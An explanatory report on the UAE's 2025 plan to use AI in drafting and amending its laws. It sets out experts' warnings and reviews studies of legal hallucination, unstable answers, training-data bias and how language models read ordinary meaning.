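# Experts' warnings about the UAE's plan to use AI in writing its laws

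## What the UAE announced and what the experts said

In April 2025 the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would use artificial intelligence to help write, review and amend its laws. It set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office under the Cabinet to build the system, which it calls the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem. Within a week the Financial Times had published reactions from four academics and warnings from researchers it did not name. Later critics have drawn heavily on that article. The worries are that AI models invent things and give unstable answers, that they pick up bias from the text they learn from, that users cannot find out why a model answered as it did, and that a model may not read a law as a person would. The researchers also asked for guardrails, meaning limits set in advance on what the AI may do or propose, and for supervision by people who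 can reject its suggestions.

### The Cabinet decision of 14 April 2025

Federal law in the UAE starts in the Cabinet. According to the UAE Government's official portal, ministers prepare a bill and send it to the Federal National Council, which may pass, amend or reject it. The bill then goes to the President for approval and to the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, for ratification. The Federal National Council cannot block a bill, even one containing an error made in the Cabinet. If it rejects a bill, or makes changes that the President or the rulers dislike, the President may still promulgate the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it. The UAE Government's *Government in the United Arab Emirates* describes the Federal National Council as "consultative". Between sessions of the Supreme Council, the President and the Cabinet can issue urgent measures as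 decree-laws. The rulers review these within a week of convening, according to the UAE Ministry of State for Federal National Council Affairs.

*Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the Dubai Media Office's official readout, describes a national database that links federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. The AI would use it to track the daily effect of laws on people and the economy, look for gaps and inconsistencies, and follow legal developments abroad. It would also "regularly suggest updates to our legislation", in the words of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister and ruler of Dubai. The Cabinet expected the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent by saving time on research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. Officials gave no baseline for the figure, so the announcement doesn't show how long a law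 takes now or how long it would take afterwards. They also didn't explain who would check the AI's proposals, and mentioned only governance that "blends human insight with AI efficiency".

Hesham Elrafei, a solicitor who drafts laws in the UAE, defended the plan much more strongly. According to Malay Mail (2025), which drew on a report in The Telegraph, Elrafei argued that AI can analyse court judgments, identify a problem and suggest legislation to close the gap, and that it can adapt laws that have worked in other countries. Elrafei contrasted this with parliaments, "where laws get stuck in endless political debates". The contrast is a little odd for the UAE, where the parliamentary body only advises. Any delay that AI would reduce there presumably comes from research, drafting and agreement within government.

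### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times published Chloe Cornish's article, *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first*, on 20 April 2025. The University of Bath (2025) recorded the computer scientist Marina De Vos's contribution under the same headline, as did the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) for Keegan McBride's commentary. The other two experts were Vincent Straub of Oxford University and Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School.

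Straub gave the bluntest warning, saying that AI models "continue to hallucinate" and have "reliability issues and robustness issues", and that "we can't trust them." Reliability here roughly means giving correct answers consistently, and robustness means still doing so when the input changes, such as when someone rewords the question.

The word "hallucinate" points to language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and software adjusts it after comparing each prediction with the real word. The finished model writes by adding a word or a piece of a word at a time. It has no rulebook and no dependable copy of the law to draw on. Medaglia (2025) explains in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* that this gives such models an inherent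 tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present something false or non-existent as fact. If a drafter asks which article of a law covers some matter, the model may supply a number simply because a number of that form usually comes next. Developers can reduce the problem by letting the model search a collection of real laws before it answers, and the UAE's planned database could serve that purpose.

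Straub is a doctoral researcher working mainly on men's health, social epidemiology and reproductive genetics, according to Oxford Population Health's *Vincent Straub*. He is also interested in AI governance and was previously affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. His remark is best taken as an informed statement about AI models in general, since he cited no test of a model on Emirati law. He also liked parts of the plan. Opanasenko, in *The United Arab Emirates wants to be the first in the world*, a summary of Cornish's article for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, reports that Straub thought it unusual for a government to want AI that anticipates the need for legal changes. Straub added that the plan might save money that governments now pay law firms to review legislation.

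De Vos worried about a different failure, that the AI might propose something "really, really weird that makes sense to a machine" but that would make no sense to implement in a human society. This is harder to guard against than hallucination. A clerk can catch a citation to a nonexistent article by checking the official gazette, but a proposal like this could be foolish even if every citation were right, and only someone who judged the policy itself would notice.

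De Vos is not opposed to computer-aided lawmaking, and had worked on a small version of the same idea more than a decade before the UAE's announcement. Her University of Bath profile lists legal reasoning, explainable AI and answer set programming among her interests. In answer set programming, the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer finds one. *A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013), which De Vos co-wrote, expressed separate sets of legal rules in formal logic. Given scenarios that each described a course of action, the program looked for those in which the sets of rules led to contradictory outcomes. A second technique, inductive logic programming, then used these conflicts as examples to learn how to revise the rules that had caused them. The case study was a university that had to change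 its studentship programme after the government brought in new immigration regulations.

A lawyer with the right training can read every rule in a system like that, unlike the numbers inside a language model. But the computer works only with the scenarios people give it, so a revision could handle all of them and still produce an absurd result in a case nobody listed. De Vos's warning would therefore apply even if the UAE used no language models, though Straub's point about hallucination would be much weaker.

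Medaglia and McBride mostly described the plan's ambition. Medaglia, who works on digital government and AI in the public sector according to Copenhagen Business School's *Rony Medaglia*, saw an "underlying ambition to basically turn AI into some sort of co-legislator" and called the plan "very bold". PYMNTS's *UAE Eyes Future of Governance with AI as Co-Legislator* (2025) took both quotations from the Financial Times. Neither phrase is a criticism. He made his criticisms six months later in the policymaking paper, arguing that AI can help drafters find ambiguities and connections with earlier acts but brings risks of hallucination, discrimination and opacity.

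McBride was then a lecturer in AI, government and policy, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Keegan McBride*. The institute's *Bureaucracy and Artificial Intelligence* describes his project on how public bodies reconcile their existing values with new AI systems, and notes that he has since become director for science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. He told Cornish that the UAE had had an "easier time" with sweeping digitalisation than many democracies: "They're able to move fast. They can sort of experiment with things." The same speed could also let a government adopt a bad law quickly, though McBride did not say this in his published remarks.

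Cornish attributed the remaining warnings only to "researchers", who said that the AI might become inscrutable to its users, that its training data might bias it, and that it might not interpret laws in the same way as humans. Unnamed researchers also called for guardrails and human supervision. They may have been the same four academics or others whom Cornish consulted, so readers can't judge the expertise behind each claim. The concerns about bias and opacity do have a named source in Medaglia's later paper, but the doubt about interpretation, the most specifically legal of the warnings, remains anonymous.

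The speakers had few details to go on. Cornish reported that it was unclear which AI system the government would use, and experts thought it might have to combine more than one. ZME Science pointed out that officials had also not explained how they would keep the tools safe and accountable. A week after the article, Ismail and Finnerty (2025), in *AI & Lawmaking in the UAE*, a commentary for the law firm Boodle Hatfield, observed that it was also unclear how autonomous the AI would be. This may be the most important gap, because a model that produces finished bills could do much more damage than one that gives a human drafter a list of clashing articles, even if both hallucinated equally often.

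Some details came later. The Star's *AI will soon help draft laws in this Middle Eastern country* (2025), an AFP Relaxnews story from May, mentions initial tests, and Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* covers a government white paper of January 2026. In November 2026, the Cabinet's secretary general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was still developing the system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a news report from Dubai.

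### How the warnings spread

Other outlets picked up the story within days and muddled the attributions. Dillon's *UAE turns to AI to draft the laws of the future*, on the British site Legal Cheek, combined hallucination, bias and unpredictable reasoning into a single warning from "Researchers from Oxford University and elsewhere", though Cornish had not named a source for the point about bias. Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* credited the concerns to "legal scholars", although none of the four named academics is one. The Jerusalem Post, in an article that a "news analysis system" helped to write, quoted De Vos's remark at length and attributed it to "a researcher". The Decoder presented the bias warning as its own, adding that flawed data could lead to discriminatory proposals. A reader of several of these pieces might well think that many experts had reached the same view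 independently, when much of the material came from Cornish's interviews.

ZME Science also follows De Vos's point about what an AI might propose with a stronger claim, that the AI "could end up deciding people's lives". But under the plan the Cabinet announced, the AI suggests changes, and the President and the rulers still have to approve a law.

Two news reports overstated the plan. The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) described a system "expected to automate 70% of lawmaking", a much larger claim than that the process would be up to 70 percent faster. Scottish Legal News' *United Arab Emirates to use AI to write laws* said that AI would write judicial rulings as well as laws. Sheikh Mohammed had said only that the system would connect laws with judicial rulings, which means the AI would analyse the rulings.

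The first reaction in the UAE was warmer. Barakat (2025) reported in the Khaleej Times article *AI to suggest updates to UAE laws* that legal experts applauded the decision. One of them, Ahmad Al Khalil, a partner at the firm Crimson Legal, called it "a pivotal moment". Like the academics abroad, Al Khalil also called for human oversight, telling the newspaper that it "remains crucial, particularly regarding rights, equity, and interpretation".

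Ismail and Finnerty repeated the warning about hallucination, but said the UAE's Supreme Federal Court can act as a "fail-safe" because it can strike down unconstitutional laws. This is a weak safeguard against hallucination, because a law can refer to a non-existent article or contradict another law without violating the constitution. A court would also normally discover the mistake only after the law had begun to affect people.

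A few commentators raised new concerns. ZME Science warned that someone could deliberately use AI to slip small, hard-to-spot changes into bills to benefit powerful interests, and argued that the UAE has few ways for the public to challenge a bad result. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* likewise treats the concentration of power as the primary danger. Besides regular bias audits and compulsory human review, *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025), from the Dubai firm BSA Law, calls for stronger cybersecurity around sensitive material and for consistent data-protection rules between the federal system and the free zones, which are business districts with their own regulations. While the four academics discussed what the AI might get wrong, BSA Law also considered the database behind it, which would combine court rulings and government records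 and would need protection however well the AI performed.

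## Invented and inconsistent legal text

Straub's complaint that AI models hallucinate and are unreliable covers several faults, some much easier to find than others. Suppose Article 9 of a 40-article tenancy law lets a landlord raise the rent once a year with 90 days' notice, and a ministry asks a language model to draft an amendment that caps each increase at 5 percent.

The draft might contain hallucinations, which can be fabrications or misstatements. It might fabricate a provision by exempting "the dwellings listed in Article 52" when the law ends at Article 40, or misstate a real one by mentioning "the 60 days' notice required by Article 9" when Article 9 requires 90. The model might also be unstable, answering yes when the drafter asks whether the cap covers leases signed before the amendment, then no when the drafter repeats the question in the same words. Finally, the draft might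 introduce a contradiction even if every citation in it is correct. For example, it might let landlords raise the rent by up to 5 percent at every renewal. If some tenants renew every six months and Article 9 stays in force, the law would both permit and forbid a second increase in the same year.

A contradiction is the hardest error to find, because someone has to read the new clause alongside every provision it might affect, including those in other laws.

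### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate is a problem in a long law. Suppose a model gets each cross-reference wrong 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. A law with 200 cross-references would then contain two errors on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). To lower that chance to 1 percent, the model could get only about one reference in 20,000 wrong.

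These figures are illustrative, and they assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Errors often share a cause, such as an old copy of a law whose articles have since been renumbered. If the 200 references fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 1 percent chance of being entirely wrong, the risk of any error drops to about 18 percent. The average is still two errors per law, because any law with errors now has at least ten.

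Checking helps in a different way. If errors are independent and a checker catches nine out of ten, the risk of a faulty law is again about 18 percent, but such a law will usually have only one error left. Ten errors with one cause may be easier to notice than a single isolated one.

### Tests on UAE law

The most relevant evidence comes from *HELM Arabic Enterprise*, a leaderboard that Stanford University published in May 2026. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry tested models on 200 questions that Arabic legal experts had written about UAE civil, commercial and penal law. The models answered each question both "open-book", with the relevant statute provided, and "closed-book", from what they had learned in training. Another language model graded the answers.

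The best open-book score was 0.99 out of 1, but the best closed-book score was only 0.495. LLM-X, a model from Arabic.AI, which helped develop the leaderboard, got the best closed-book score. The other models tested included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. To treat all models alike, the researchers switched off "thinking", the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer.

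A model drafting Emirati law from memory would therefore be very likely to misstate it. The open-book result is much more encouraging for the UAE, whose planned database could supply the text. But the researchers gave each model the right statute, which a drafting system would first have to find.

Newer models do better. *Jais 3* (November 2026) describes a family of Arabic language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and its partners. It also gives scores on the same questions with thinking switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.6 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 78.3, Claude Sonnet 5 77.3 and the university's Jais-3-32B 73.4. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now have stronger models.

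Each of these scores combines open-book and closed-book answers. If the two halves count equally, GPT-5.6 Sol must have answered at least about 61 percent of the closed-book questions correctly, even if it got every open-book question right. That is clearly better than 0.495, although the comparison is rough because the Jais team used its own grader and removed 11 flawed questions.

Three AI models reviewed the questions that strong models had got wrong, and the team dropped a question only if all three found a serious flaw. For about half of the 11 dropped questions, the reviewing models found the flaw in the reference answer, which suggests that the people who prepared the test had also made mistakes about UAE law. Two of the three reviewers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were also among the models being scored, so they were not entirely neutral.

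For a drafter, a blank where the article number should be is much safer than a plausible guess. In a separate test of general factual knowledge, *Jais 3* reports how often models declined to answer when they didn't give a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined in less than 2 percent of these cases and gave a wrong answer in the rest. The Jais 3 models declined in more than 68 percent of these cases in Arabic when they used their longer thinking mode, but they also attempted fewer questions.

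### Longer answers and legal agents

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write full answers to 21 exam questions, which gave the models more chances to cite sources than short answers would. Each model answered every question under three sets of instructions, producing 189 answers. A law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in the answers. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number matched nothing real, or if the model quoted content that contradicted the original, so the results combine fabrication and misstatement.

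The graduate marked 14.8 percent of mentions of laws as hallucinated (381 of 2,575) and 66.9 percent of mentions of precedents (295 of 441). The rate for laws matters more for drafting legislation, but the rate for precedents is also relevant because the UAE wants its system to draw on court rulings.

All three models hallucinated less when the researchers added the text of the relevant statutes to a prompt that already contained sample answers. The share of hallucinated mentions of laws and precedents fell from 17.6 to 5.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8 to 22.8 percent for o3, and from 11.5 to 10.2 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's low starting rate is a little misleading, because a model can hallucinate less simply by citing less. With neither samples nor statutes, it mentioned only 103 laws and precedents, while o3 mentioned 681, and the expert graders gave GPT-4o the lowest marks.

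These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have since appeared, so the percentages probably overstate how often a current model would invent a law.

A lawmaking system might well work as an agent, a model that plans several steps and uses tools such as a statute search. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 legal agents on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Qwen, and most had a tool for looking up the exact text of an article. Even the best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89.0 percent of its runs.

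The 89 percent figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would invent a law in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, keeping a closed-ended question only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts. They also counted 27 kinds of error, including non-existent statutes, missed exceptions, wrong deadlines and badly chosen tools.

They also found that when the agent's final answer to an objective question was correct, its reasoning contained at least one error about the law or the facts in 68 percent of runs on average. A drafter who checked only the answer would miss these errors, and the agent might rely on the same faulty reasoning elsewhere in a bill.

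Zhou and colleagues also found that errors cluster. Mistakes about deadlines and mistakes about routes of appeal occurred in the same run 2.82 times as often as chance would predict. Confusion about which law outranks another and confusion between legal doctrines occurred together 7.07 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers did not study repeated cross-references, but their results are a good reason to doubt the assumption of independent errors behind the 87 percent figure.

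### Unstable answers

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word, and so always give the same answer to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 questions based on real court cases. Each question gave the facts and both parties' arguments and asked who should win. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes picked a different winner when asked exactly the same question again. These were hard cases, and newer versions have replaced all three models.

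The Jais team ran its own, much newer models three times on the UAE-law questions, and their scores typically varied by about one percentage point. Individual answers could still have changed more than the scores did, since one answer may become right as another becomes wrong.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, which is what Straub meant by a lack of robustness. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes this problem in questions about what legal words mean, and adds that even if rewording never changed a model's answers, judges should be wary of it if it were wrong a fifth of the time.

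Some variation between an AI's drafts is harmless, because two competent people would also word a rent cap differently. Variation matters when it changes the substance, such as whether the cap covers existing leases. Repeating the same request several times takes little effort and will reveal some of these cases.

### Whether errors make AI untrustworthy

Straub concluded that "we can't trust" these models, but human drafters make mistakes too. The US Affordable Care Act offered tax credits for health insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State". Read literally, this excluded people in states where the federal government ran the exchange. Schneier on Security calls the wording a single typo in a 900-page law, and notes that it nearly brought down the reform before the Supreme Court excused the error in 2015.

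The example shows that a drafter can make serious errors and still be worth employing, but not that AI makes as few errors as people do. Showing that would require measuring both on the same bills, which nobody seems to have done. If one system helps to draft every law, it may also repeat the same mistake in all of them, while separate teams of people would probably make different mistakes.

Straub's conclusion is therefore convincing for text that nobody checks. For text that goes through checks, it depends on which faults the checks catch.

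The simplest check is to have ordinary software compare every citation with a register of laws in force. It would immediately find that the tenancy law has no Article 52. A system can also retrieve the relevant articles before the model writes anything, but this is less dependable. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik a purpose-built search system for Polish procurement law. The models did reasonably well in the multiple-choice part of an official exam for adjudicators, but they still hallucinated and cited provisions incorrectly, and none passed the part in which candidates write a judgment. The paper also cites an earlier test in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources had hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent.

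Retrieval also does little to prevent contradictions unless the system happens to retrieve the provision that conflicts with the new clause. A formal logic check like De Vos's earlier system is better suited to finding them, and an AI model can now help translate the law into rules.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes a test on Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already found a conflict in that section. In the test case, a husband has owned and lived in a house for years, his wife has lived there for only one, and they sell it because her job moves. The section reduces the normal limit on the exemption for people who sell early, but it describes that limit only as "whichever is applicable" and doesn't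 make clear which one applies. Depending on the reading, the couple can exempt up to $500,000 or up to $375,000.

When the researchers first asked GPT-4o in general terms to look for inconsistencies, it missed the conflict. When they hinted that two rules sometimes gave different outcomes, it picked the wrong pair of rules. It succeeded only when they pointed to the phrase "whichever is applicable". Giving it a set of logical rules did not improve its results.

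They then wrote both readings as rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and had the program compare the results. It flagged the conflict every time, but only after they had corrected four errors in their translation. The early version contained just one of the two readings, so it could not have detected the conflict. It also let one spouse's years in the house count for both. GPT-5 helped find these errors by comparing the rules with code by Lawsky, who already knew the answer. A drafter with a new bill wouldn't have such code to compare against. The study also covers just one section of one law, although Yadamsuren and colleagues hope that similar tools will warn drafters of conflicts before a bill passes.

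The two kinds of check cover different faults:

| Fault | Looking up the source text | Formal logic check |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Catches it if the register of laws is complete | Catches it if the rules include every real article |
| Misstatement | Catches wrong numbers and quotations, but may miss a misleading paraphrase | Catches it only if the original article is translated correctly |
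| Instability | Misses it, because a model can read the same text differently each time | Gives the same result every time, but a model may translate the law differently each time |
| Contradiction | Misses it unless the search finds the conflicting provision | Catches it if the rules include both provisions and each plausible reading |

Neither software check would catch an absurd proposal of the kind De Vos feared if it were consistent with existing law, though human reviewers might.

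### Answering questions is not drafting

In most of these tests, models answered questions about existing law. A drafter writes rules for cases that haven't happened yet, and there is no single correct text to compare them with. Good scores may therefore be weak evidence that a model can draft laws well.

Writing seems to be harder for models. In the Polish exam, the same models that coped with multiple choice failed to write an acceptable judgment. Mai and colleagues found that when models wrote Arabic business articles from a summary of the facts, many added facts that the summary didn't support, even though it contained everything they needed. A model that does this when drafting a bill could add an exemption that no minister asked for.

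*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of legislative drafting. Researchers had six models write the official statement of reasons for each of a set of changes to Romanian law. Each model wrote five versions per change, 450 texts in total. The researchers compared these with the real statements, partly by checking whether the article numbers, laws and dates matched. This could reveal some wrong citations, but it would also penalise a model for citing a different law that was equally relevant. More importantly, the models were explaining changes that people had already drafted, so the test couldn't show whether they would write clauses that contradict existing law.

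*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) says that commercial models are still limited at drafting law, although specially trained ones can produce impressive private legal documents such as contracts. This is an assessment by legal scholars and is not based on a count of errors.

Governments have already used AI on real laws, but these cases don't test whether it produces invented or inconsistent text. Schneier on Security describes a 2023 ordinance on water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil, which a council member wrote with ChatGPT and the council passed unanimously. The other members didn't know that AI had written it. Their votes suggest that the text looked normal, but a well-written clause with a hidden contradiction can look normal too. In Ohio, officials began using AI in 2020 to revise the state's administrative code, and Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, claims that it helped remove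 2.2 million words of unnecessary rules. The word count doesn't show whether any of the cuts left other rules referring to deleted text.

A proper test would give AI models and experienced drafters the same policy instructions and the same body of existing law. Lawyers who didn't know who had written each bill could then count the fabrications, misstatements and contradictions. Repeated runs would show how much the models' drafts varied in substance. The UAE could run such a test on its own laws before relying on the system.

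## Biased training data and readings of law unlike a human's

A bill can suit the UAE badly even if it contains no invented articles or contradictions. Suppose the ministry working on the tenancy law asks a model for a new rule on deposits. The model might recommend the English rule because its training data included far more English tenancy law than Emirati. It might interpret "dwelling" to include a rented bed in a shared room when most tenants and landlords would not. Or it might make no mistakes about the law or its vocabulary, but recommend a rule that meets the ministry's target and leaves tenants worse off. More Arabic training data could help with the borrowed English rule, but would not fix a badly chosen target.

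### How the data could mislead

The unnamed researchers Cornish cites warned of biased training data without explaining how the bias would arise. The simplest cause is too little UAE law in the training data, which leads a model to fill the gaps from whatever it was trained on more. A model may also treat what officials did, as shown in old rulings and administrative records, as what they should do. Finally, a system that judges laws by their recorded effects will overlook any effect that nobody records.

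Thin coverage is a particular worry in the UAE because the country has more than one kind of law. Federal legislation is in Arabic and follows the civil-law tradition, in which written codes are the main source of law. It also includes elements of Islamic law, especially on family and inheritance. But the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own civil and commercial rules and their own courts. Those courts work in English and follow the common-law tradition, which gives judges' past decisions much more weight. An English-language collection of texts on "UAE law" may therefore contain a lot about the free zones, where international firms do business, and much less about the codes that govern an ordinary tenancy.

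Natural Arabic text of any kind is scarce, even for a team trying to collect it. The main stage of training described in *Jais 3* used 201.5 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Natural Arabic from the web and literature made up 19 percent of these tokens. Another 44 percent was translated or machine-generated text, and 25 percent was repeated from the earlier training of the models the team was adapting. The rest included Arabic books from partners and English documents on finance. The Jais team says natural Arabic "runs out long before the token budget", and that much of what exists is classical, religious or news prose.

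Cleaning the training data also removes some Arabic text. One filter's original setting would have rejected 54.4 percent of a set of classical and religious texts. The team loosened it, which reduced the figure to 9.6 percent.

Translating text into Arabic doesn't necessarily teach a model about Arab law. If the text is an English discussion of evictions, the model learns to discuss English evictions in Arabic. These figures describe the supply of Arabic text, not the UAE's lawmaking system, which may use a different model. They also don't show how much of the text was about law, but *ALARB* (Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2025) notes that Arabic is absent from influential multilingual collections of legal text.

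### Does the bias show up in legal answers?

The closest test comes from Saudi Arabia. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested three freely available models on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart. When asked which article covered a given matter, the models cited the right European article 94 to 100 percent of the time, but the right Saudi article only about 7 to 40 percent of the time.

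Whether the questions were in Arabic or English made no consistent difference. The weakness therefore lay in the models' knowledge of Saudi law, not their Arabic, so a drafter couldn't avoid it by switching to English. The models did worst on deadlines that appear only in the regulations implementing the Saudi law. In six of nine replies, they attributed these deadlines to an article of the law itself.

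The study is small, because usage limits held Alrajeh to 372 of 720 planned responses, and only 55 of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did best on the Saudi law. The gap is probably due to thin coverage in training data, but Alrajeh didn't measure how often either law appears there. The models lacked information about Saudi law, which supplying the right text could largely fix. The errors don't appear to come from European law. Some questions asked for the Saudi article on a right that exists only in the GDPR, and none of the 15 replies gave the GDPR's article number.

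Other studies do find that models substitute one country's rules for another's. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, on matters such as unemployment insurance. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 percent of their English replies and China's rules in 53.3 percent of their Chinese replies. Without that instruction, they more often compared several countries or answered in general terms.

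*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to 32 models in 12 languages. In languages other than English, an average of 50 percent of replies included the American answer, compared with the 26 percent expected if the models favoured no country. Models often gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one. Among countries that share a language, the larger ones tended to dominate. In Spanish, for example, Mexico and Spain were overrepresented, while Honduras and Bolivia were underrepresented. Neither study tested Arabic, but if the same pattern holds there, a question in Arabic would bring up Egyptian or Saudi rules more often than Emirati ones.

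A lawmaking system would presumably be told that it was drafting for the UAE, which should prevent the crudest of these errors. But if a drafter asks for "a normal notice period" without saying by whose standard, the model may fill the gap from its training data.

### When more data makes it worse

Adding local records helps where training data is sparse, but it can reinforce past practice. Abu Shairah and colleagues collected 13,344 rulings from Saudi commercial courts. Plaintiffs won 62 percent, defendants won 5 percent, and the courts dismissed the rest. A model trained to predict these verdicts would learn to expect the plaintiff to win whenever a court decided for one side.

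That pattern may be fair, since people with weak claims often don't sue, but it's impossible to tell from the rulings alone. Suppose UAE tribunals had for years let landlords keep deposits without showing receipts for repairs. A model that drafted a new deposit rule from those rulings might write that practice into law, even if the ministry wanted the new rule to end it.

Gaps in the data matter most for the Cabinet's plan to have AI track the daily effects of laws. Registered rents and formal complaints are recorded, but a tenant's extra cash payments to a landlord, or decision to move out without complaining, may not be. If a 5 percent rent cap led landlords to demand extra cash, the database could show rents under control and the AI might recommend a stricter cap. A careful human analyst with the same records could make the same mistake, but might also have heard about the cash payments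 from a neighbour.

### Ordinary meaning

The warning that AI may not interpret laws as people do is about language, and it could apply even to a model with excellent data on UAE law. In law, the ordinary meaning of a text is what its words would convey to a typical reader of the language. The usual example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ambulance is a vehicle in any dictionary, but many people would say the rule doesn't keep it out when someone has collapsed there. A drafter who relied on a model to predict such reactions could approve a clause that the public understood quite differently.

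*Prompting from the bench* tested how well AI models predict people's readings of insurance policies. About 30 American English speakers had already judged each of 138 scenarios based on real policies. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each scenario, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered.

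In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine wordings. A single odd reply was enough to put a combination in that total, though, and the most convoluted wordings would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15 models, gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Several small models did far worse, and two of them answered "covered" to every scenario in the plainest wording.

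GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plainest wording, its responses predicted the majority view in 83 percent of scenarios, though only after the researchers used the human answers to set the best cut-off. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 percent.

In one of the cases where GPT-4's reading differed from most people's, an artist fills her bath with paint to dip sculptures in. The bath cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, perhaps because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "yes".

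Most of these models are old or small. *Prompting from the bench* also describes a 2026 follow-up in which Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5. With reasoning on, GPT-5's answers were fairly consistent across wordings but still didn't track human judgments well.

Other researchers have found a much closer match. In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey on what counts as a vehicle, and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and theirs. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) reproduced patterns from three published studies of how lay people judge negligence, consent and contracts with AI models. Like the human participants, the models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. Models may have been trained on published results like these, a concern that Kruse addresses,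 so a new survey would be a stronger test.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any model could match them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which people and models answered questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's rating was 21 to 23 points from the group average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. By that measure, asking one of these models is about as good as asking one person, which is useful but doesn't replace asking many people.

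The American results may not carry over to the UAE. Corbo (2026) points out in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* that models learn from written text and may miss how people speak offline or in a particular region. When an American judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described a sled and left out the knitted cap the word means in some places. Arabic varies greatly between regions, and official Arabic differs from what people speak at home. Most UAE residents are foreigners, and many of them would read a tenancy law in translation. The government would have to decide who the typical reader is before comparing a model with that reader.

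### Losing the minority reading

Even a model that reliably gives the majority's reading can mislead a drafter. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. All had the official marking rules and a reference answer. The examiners and models broadly agreed on ten of the answers.

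The other five answered a question about when a director's acts bind a company. Some candidates reached the right result but didn't cite the deciding section, which protects outsiders who act in good faith. The marking rules didn't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. Two examiners treated such an answer as good and gave it 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third treated the reasoning as unusable and gave it 1 or 2.

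Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three gave marks between the lenient and strict ranges. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, gave marks close to the strict examiner's, though they didn't stay within the strict range. More capable models were no more likely to mark like the strict examiner.

Where the rule didn't cover a case, most models did what most of the humans did, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that AI reads rules in an alien way. But drafters often want to know whether a clause could cause a dispute, and the models would have misled them about this. Someone who consulted several models would probably have concluded that the marking rules were clear, even though a qualified examiner read them quite differently.

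The evidence is slight, since the "majority" was two people, the disagreement concerned one exam question, and the rule that didn't address the point was a marking scheme, not a statute. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that a text has only one reasonable reading.

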